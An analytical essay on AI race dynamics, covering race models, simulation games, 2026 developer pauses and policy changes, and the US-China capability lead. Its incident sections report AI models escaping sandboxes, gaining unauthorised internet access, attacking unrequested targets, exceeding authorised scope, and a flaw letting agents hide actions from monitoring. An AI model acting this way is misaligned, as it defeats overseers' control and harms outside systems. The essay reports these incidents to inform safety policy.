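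In the model, both states take fewer precautions if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy racing an autocracy will also reduce its own precautions in response.

The formula for a lead does not hold in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). The draft models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can use it without risk, so each state has a reason to wait.

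In this model, a clear lead can be more dangerous than a close race. If enmity is high and the trailing state's technology has a decent chance of working, that state may use it at once, before understanding the risks, because waiting would probably mean losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. The leader may also move early, partly to finish before its desperate rival causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race in which runners who are hopelessly behind give up, while those a little closer cut corners.

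For Aschenbrenner's plan, this means a lead might have to be very large before it made anyone safer. China would have to be so far behind that a reckless attempt had little chance of success. Before then, the United States' growing lead might make China more reckless. The draft considers only the safest equilibrium for each set of conditions, so real states could act less safely than it predicts.

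Safety research can also backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful technology at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that, the trailing state prefers to wait. Research that reduced the risk from just over 17% to just under it would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A larger reduction would help, because each use would be much safer.

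This problem is smaller when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will probably use the dangerous version anyway. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share alignment research with China, and in this model the case for sharing it is strongest when enmity between the two countries is highest.

Some dangers remain even after everyone stops improving the technology. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines a race between firms under this condition and finds that risk restrains them only if it grows as the technology improves. Suppose existing AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, and a better model would carry the same chance. Stopping would then make nobody safer, so the danger gives the firms no reason to stop. Raising the risk equally for every model even prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect. If this is right, officials who learn that AI is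 already very dangerous may not want to slow down unless they also believe that the next model will be more dangerous.

A race can also reach a point where developers deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "suicide region". In its model, the winner gets a large prize, everyone shares the harm from a catastrophe, and competitors always deploy AGI earlier than a planner acting for society would. Making developers liable for harm could deter them. Verification slows the development phase but makes the final stage of the race less stable.

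### What the models leave out

The 2013 model assumes a trade-off between safety and speed, so it can't show that competition reduces safety. It does show how large the effect would be for a given lead and level of enmity. But some safety work makes a product better, since customers and armies want an AI that follows instructions. Competition might therefore encourage that work while leading developers to neglect work that only slows them down, such as six months of extra tests on a model that already seems to work.

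Teams in the 2013 race also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers have to estimate it, so the unilateralist's curse could make a real race more dangerous than the model suggests, even if nobody deliberately accepted a high risk. But a small accident might frighten real developers into slowing down, which can't happen in the model because its only test comes at the end of the race.

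The 2013 model fixes the gap between the teams. Nobody can steal or sabotage a rival's work or start a war over it, and safety researchers don't learn more if they have an extra year. Later models allow states to catch up but still treat each one as a single decision-maker, even though a president, a project director and a safety team may want different things. The models also mostly concern how to behave in a race that has already begun. Studying whether rivals could agree not to race requires a different kind of game.

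Nobody knows the true values of enmity, decisiveness or µ for superintelligence. The models are useful for working out whether a change would increase or reduce safety, but a figure such as 0.33 is not a forecast.

### People in an artificial race

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it also added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

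The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Many players chose unsafe development even when the risk could reach 90%.

Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and this result held in every version of the analysis. Players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead, which fits the model of Stafford and colleagues, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.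 The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the tests should be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

The experiment doesn't settle whether competition reduces safety, because every participant was competing and there was no comparison group developing the same imaginary technology without a rival. The setback also harmed only the participant who took the risk, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone.

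### Playing out the race

Katzke and Futerman also support their argument with games in which people play governments and AI companies. The fullest account is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). It covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total.

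Players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn stands for about two years. Each team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, and the facilitator then reveals what happens. Teams can spy on each other, sign treaties, recruit scientists or blockade Taiwan. Research moves them along a fixed path towards "radically transformative AI", which covers AGI and other systems of similar power. When a team deploys such a system, a roll of the dice usually helps decide whether it is safe.

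In the games, the companies generally started racing each other. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but ignored it until near the end or tried to get someone else to pay for it. The facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a chance to wait in almost every game, but no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern.

Leads were hard to keep in the games. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and several teams often reached transformative AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one signatory cheated.

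Some of the results favour a national project. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalisation was the most effective way to solve coordination problems, especially alongside an international agreement. Chinese teams found it easier to nationalise than American teams, which more often formed partnerships in which the companies still decided when to deploy. Games also tended to go better when players paused development before AGI, though the facilitators thought a pause was perhaps less realistic.

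Players representing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American one. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's claim that China might well skip precautions, but it is very weak evidence of how Beijing would act, because most of the players were young, educated and from Europe or North America. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one, so there is little reason to trust the players' portrayal of the Chinese leadership.

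The paper reports other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and then wrote about what they remembered. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so most of their findings are stated as "often" or "in quite a few games" rather than as counts. They built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality. At least 39 groups included people who knew the field well, many of whom would already have had views about AI races.

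The rules also encourage racing. Teams have victory conditions and the game ends in a few hours, so a team that waits on the last turn may lose its chance to win. This weakens the most striking result, that nobody ever delayed. Players also faced no real consequences from an unlucky dice roll. Real officials would have far more to lose from a disaster, but also more to lose from coming second.

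## What AI developers have done under competition

Real AI companies delayed training runs and releases several times in 2026 while competing hard for customers and investors, unlike the teams in the Intelligence Rising games, which never delayed a deployment for safety. Some of these companies have also loosened their safety promises, citing their rivals. None has orders to win no matter what, so their conduct is only indirect evidence about a national project. But they lose real money when they wait, which players in a game do not.

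### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards at higher levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

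Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Instead, Anthropic recommends safety measures for the whole industry, sets goals for its own safety work, and reports on the risks of its models. Semafor reported in February that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, have an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

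The research organisation GovAI summarises the company's reasons in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

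Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, takes much of the responsibility for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that the company had committed to pause even if others did not, and he blames Anthropic for that. A critic in the comments on the piece at the forum LessWrong rejects this account, arguing that the policy could have said so if the promise had always depended on rivals. The critic calls the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

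This is close to an admission that competition weakens safety commitments, since Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason. It also supports Aschenbrenner's claim that only a developer with a comfortable lead is in a position to stop. But almost any company could use the same reasoning to excuse itself. If every company believes that AI would be less safe with a rival ahead, none will stop.

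The managers of a national project would have the same incentive as Anthropic to decide that a model was still below a risk threshold, because halting could lose them the race. This would be true even if they had set the thresholds in advance, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends. It would help if someone else decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic may also have been more careful than its new policy suggests. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that quotes him, calls this a defensive statement made months after the fact. If Amodei is right, the four-month delay began in the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The delay also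 fits the new policy, because a company several months ahead could wait without falling behind.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

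The argument for such a clause is sensible when the danger is misuse. A terrorist will use whichever model answers his questions, so strict safeguards on one model achieve little if another lacks them. The argument doesn't work for loss of control, because a company that trains a misaligned AI adds to the danger even if a rival has already trained one.

There is also some evidence of hurried testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test recent models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, so safety may not have fallen as much as testing time did.

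A magazine profile of Amodei that Readwise reposted describes similar pressure at Anthropic. A few days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company was hurrying to keep up with rivals who were rushing out their own models. Amodei was also about to close an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion, which the profile called hardly a good time to "tap the brakes". Such pressure might make a company want to skip a test, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic did so.

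### Pauses after incidents

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

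After security incidents of its own, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

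OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted its networks further and improved its monitoring.

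So the company used the time for real safety work, though outsiders can't yet tell how well it went. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

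OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the claim that a developer in a close race can't stop at all. But OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted less than one month, much shorter than the six months of lead that Aschenbrenner imagines a government giving up.

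Withholding a model from customers also gives only limited protection against loss of control, because the company may still run the model on its own computers and use it to build the next one. OpenAI had not released the model that escaped in the summer.

The summer and September pauses followed failures, so they show that companies can react to a failure but not that they can prevent one. Reacting may be enough if every failure is small enough to recover from. With a superintelligence, however, humans might lose control in the first serious failure.

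It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. OpenAI says the September pause did real harm to its competitive position, but it has published no estimate of that harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into that pause, though it must have trained the model earlier. An eleven-day pause is probably too short for any effect to show up among the companies' irregular releases. The four-month delay of Mythos is a better example of a company giving up part of its lead, but Amodei's own estimate is the only public evidence of how much the company lost.

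### The call to slow down together

A company that pauses alone bears the whole disadvantage of pausing, so it has an obvious reason to ask rivals to pause too. In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff signed it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi says many people grew far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI's models had behaved.

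Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

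Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that now an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. This is a version of Aschenbrenner's plan to go fast early and slow down near the end, except that Amodei wants companies to coordinate instead of merging into one project.

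He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

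Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk supported Amodei too, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not reduce the danger from unreleased models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown.

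Amodei did not want China to catch up while American companies slowed down. In his essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

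The state-run China Daily was equally suspicious of Amodei, Altman and Musk, who it thought wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But the newspaper also said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Since the essay combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, the hostile response is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer that restrained both sides equally.

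Some AI developers in China feel the same pressure as their American counterparts. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a widely read September post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu specialises in kernels, low-level code that makes models run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at writing them within a year. If he slacked off, he says, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has to join "the cruel arms race". He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. Competition between companies drives Liu, and a government order to slow down might suit him if it applied to all of them.

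### A delay without an incident

By late October, Altman had explained to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not ready by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the training delay.

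If so, it is the best public example of a leading developer slowing down before something went wrong. It still followed a warning, since Amodei had urged companies in September to learn from OpenAI's failure as if it were their own. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were to follow, including people who had led work on capabilities.

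Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". The delay probably loses more progress than it would have a few years ago. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did before.

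Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's delay to pretraining because the company is the only source for it. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company also released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post concedes that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That prospectus listed safety measures among the risks to the business because they could slow the company relative to its competitors. Investors don't seem to have minded much. The shares rose about 8% early on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

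Anthropic also made itself wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety work. Amodei would like Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asks for mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and government power to slow frontier development. Diario TI reports that he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and thinks self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

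Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. Zvi also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept their promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Such access would expose trade secrets, and the companies have been reluctant to grant all of it. Competition can therefore weaken the checks that are supposed to make a slowdown credible.

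OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. It calls on every frontier laboratory to promise the same, which a project with a mandate to win could not do.

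### What carries over to a national project

A national project would avoid some of the pressures that make companies hurry. It would have no customers, funding rounds or share price to worry about, and it could keep a finished model unreleased indefinitely. Merging the American laboratories would also remove most of the rivals that Anthropic had in mind when it dropped its promise to pause, but it would not remove China as a rival.

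But companies also have financial reasons to be careful. A company whose AI breaks into someone else's computers can be sued, and OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers can leave, regulators can investigate, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. A secret project would face much less of this pressure. Its data centres might be better isolated, so that fewer accidents reached the outside world, but the public would also be less likely to hear about accidents inside them.

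Amodei describes another benefit of competition that secrecy would remove. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is a plausible example, although public criticism after its accidents would also explain it. Zvi replies that a company that leads by example also speeds up the AI race, and that the safety practices at the top are still inadequate. The race to the top depends on outsiders being able to see what a developer does, and a project that hides its methods from China will usually hide them from everyone else.

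The companies can also survive coming second. OpenAI could stop training for 11 days because it risked only losing some business to a rival. In the 2013 model's terms, enmity between companies is well below the enmity implied by a mandate to win. A national project would therefore probably be less willing to stop than the companies' record suggests, unless it had a much larger lead than any company has now.

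## Can a lead be kept, and would it be spent on alignment?

Aschenbrenner thought a 24-month lead would leave time to pause for safety and a two-month lead would leave almost none. By most measurements in 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to nine months, which is much closer to the two-month lead he feared than to 24 months.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match the best American score, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

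CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares models using a method from the study of exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each problem from the test results, assuming that a model solves a problem with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by May 2026, was about eight months behind.

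The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look only two months behind. On a well-known public coding benchmark it scored 74%, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a coding test CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had about the same overall ability as an American model released the previous December, roughly six months earlier.

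Some measurements of open-weight models give lower figures. Epoch AI found in May that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. On hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag of two leading Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The latest hacking figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, is six to seven months.

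None of these quite measures a national lead. Epoch's four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, not one country with another. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba also sells access to closed models, and OpenAI has published an open one. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. On short problems, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, but in a long attack on a simulated company network it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

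A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill it had ever seen, from two American models. Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32 in the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, those American models ran code of their own choosing about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

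Some published estimates fall outside the usual range. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that put the gap at 3% on one benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4. A percentage like this is a poor guide to time, because models months apart can score almost the same on an easy test. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says the lead has shrunk to two or three months but gives no source. In the other direction, *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and developers make their models harder to copy.

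All these figures depend on when companies release their models. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the American lead, bringing it to nine months. A secret Chinese project would make the lead smaller, but no benchmark would include it.

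Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. The table compares that with several estimates of the lead.

| What is compared | Lead in months | Amodei's 12 to 24 months as a multiple of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models and open-weight models, 2026 | 4 | 3 to 6 |
| American and Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 8 | 1.5 to 3 |
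| American and Chinese models, allowing for unreleased ones | 9 | 1.3 to 2.7 |

Even on the most generous of these estimates, the lead is shorter than the minimum Amodei asks for. He knows this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his September essay, which says that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible before slowing down.

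### Whether a month of delay costs a month of lead

The table assumes that China would keep up its present speed while the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers depend on American progress. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers train models on the answers of American models (distillation), buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price, and hear about methods that American researchers have already shown to work.

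American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put American labs about 13 months ahead, and that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. There is little evidence for the second figure, but the remaining lead of about six and a half months matches the estimate of the present gap in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

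If IFP is right, a slower American industry would give Chinese developers less to copy, and they would slow down too. ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow down. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public for another six months might not shrink it at all, because Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from. That delay would give safety researchers more time to test each model before release, but it would not slow progress inside the American labs, so researchers would have no more time before the next model arrived.

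IFP's numbers can also give a rough price for moving computing power from capabilities to alignment, as Aschenbrenner proposes. Suppose each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months. (This calculation is an illustration, not IFP's.)

A project that moved half its computing power to alignment would cut its computing advantage from 16-fold to eightfold and its lead from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still gained China 6.5 months, the United States would be 3.25 months ahead. With the same gain from distillation, moving three-quarters of the computing power would eliminate the lead.

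This loss would happen once, whereas the loss from a complete halt would grow every month. A government could therefore keep half its computers on alignment for two years and still be ahead, but not if it stopped training for that long. But the calculation assumes that progress continues at its usual rate. In an intelligence explosion, computers would also do the research, and a project that moved half of them to other work might fall behind much faster.

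### What it would take to protect the lead

Companies can distill a rival's model without spying, because anyone who can buy access to it can collect its answers. ChinaTalk describes a market in China that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries. In February Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and that MiniMax had collected about 13 million of these. A later campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges.

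Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. But when a model writes software, customers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A rival can train on that, and coding is the skill that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

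A national project that sold nothing would end distillation. This is an advantage of Aschenbrenner's plan and could add several months to the lead, but the Chinese government would then have more reason to steal the weights.

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Level three should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level four should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level five should stop those states' top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping few copies of the weights, storing them on closely monitored systems, and giving few people access to them. They expected protection against the most capable attackers to take years of further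 investment.

Most observers placed the companies at level two or three in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that they were still well short of level five. Chinese intelligence officers could have used the same flaws that let OpenAI's agents break out of its research systems in September. The long list of security issues that Anthropic found in its own systems shows that it was working on security, but also that it started with many weaknesses.

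State-grade security would slow the work down. If it slowed a project by 10%, a figure Aschenbrenner used only as an example, the project would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. That delay is worth accepting if the project would otherwise lose a seven-month lead in one theft, but not if China gets most of what it needs in other ways.

The project would also lose talent. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Many might fail to get a security clearance or not want to live under constant monitoring. Some could return to China with what they knew, which is the kind of leak the project was trying to prevent.

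A project with no customers would also be difficult to fund. American companies have so much computing power partly because they have so many customers. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Congress would need to replace the American companies' income every year.

Secrecy would also weaken outside review. A secret project could give security clearances to a few outside evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research, but they could not publish their findings for other researchers to check.

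### One project or several

The government could impose strict security on several companies without merging them. Aschenbrenner prefers one project, which would have fewer sites to guard and more computing power in one place. By the rule of thumb above, three equal companies that pooled their computers for a single model would gain about five months on everyone else. They would lose that advantage if China merged three equal companies of its own, and an American merger might well encourage China to do so.

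Merging the projects has a security drawback, because a spy inside the single project could take everything rather than only what one company knows. A single project would probably also attract the most determined attacks sooner. Forethought objected to merging mainly because it would concentrate power, and found no clear answer on whether it would help or hurt security.

Separate companies can also learn from one another's mistakes, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's agents escaped. If one project trained every advanced American model, its engineers might make the same mistake in all of them, and no competitor would be trying another method. But five companies have five chances to train something dangerous. The case for merging is therefore stronger if the first serious failure would be fatal than if early failures will be small enough to learn from.

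### Would a project told to win slow down?

Even if the project has a good lead and has kept it safe, its managers still have to decide to give up some of it to work on alignment, and recent history is not encouraging.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). His estimate is close to CAISI's. Aschenbrenner hoped that officials with a lead would feel able to use some of it for alignment, but Sacks saw the lead as a reason to hurry.

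A bigger lead might not change that. On a visit to Washington, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the answer is always "the larger, the better".

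Qian thinks that officials' fears about China do not depend much on the measured gap. If Chinese models are behind, officials point to China's engineers, electricity or data, or to how quickly its companies put AI to use. She argues that these advantages would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. A president who worries about all these things can always find an area where the lead looks too small.

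Uncertainty about the lead would discourage a pause even if the project's managers were perfectly rational. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they think the lead is equally likely to be 2, 8 or 14 months, and that a six-month pause would cut the risk of losing control of their AI from 20% to 10%. If they go ahead now, they have an 80% chance of winning with an AI they control. If they pause, there is a one-in-three chance that China will overtake them, so their chance falls to two-thirds of 90%, or 60%. A project with a mandate to win would go ahead, although its expected lead of eight months is longer than the pause.

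The managers would pause if they knew for certain they were eight months ahead. They would also pause if they thought a Chinese victory was at least 60% as good as their own, but a mandate to win rules out that view. In this example, good intelligence about China makes the project safer, whereas in the 2013 model teams were safest when they knew nothing.

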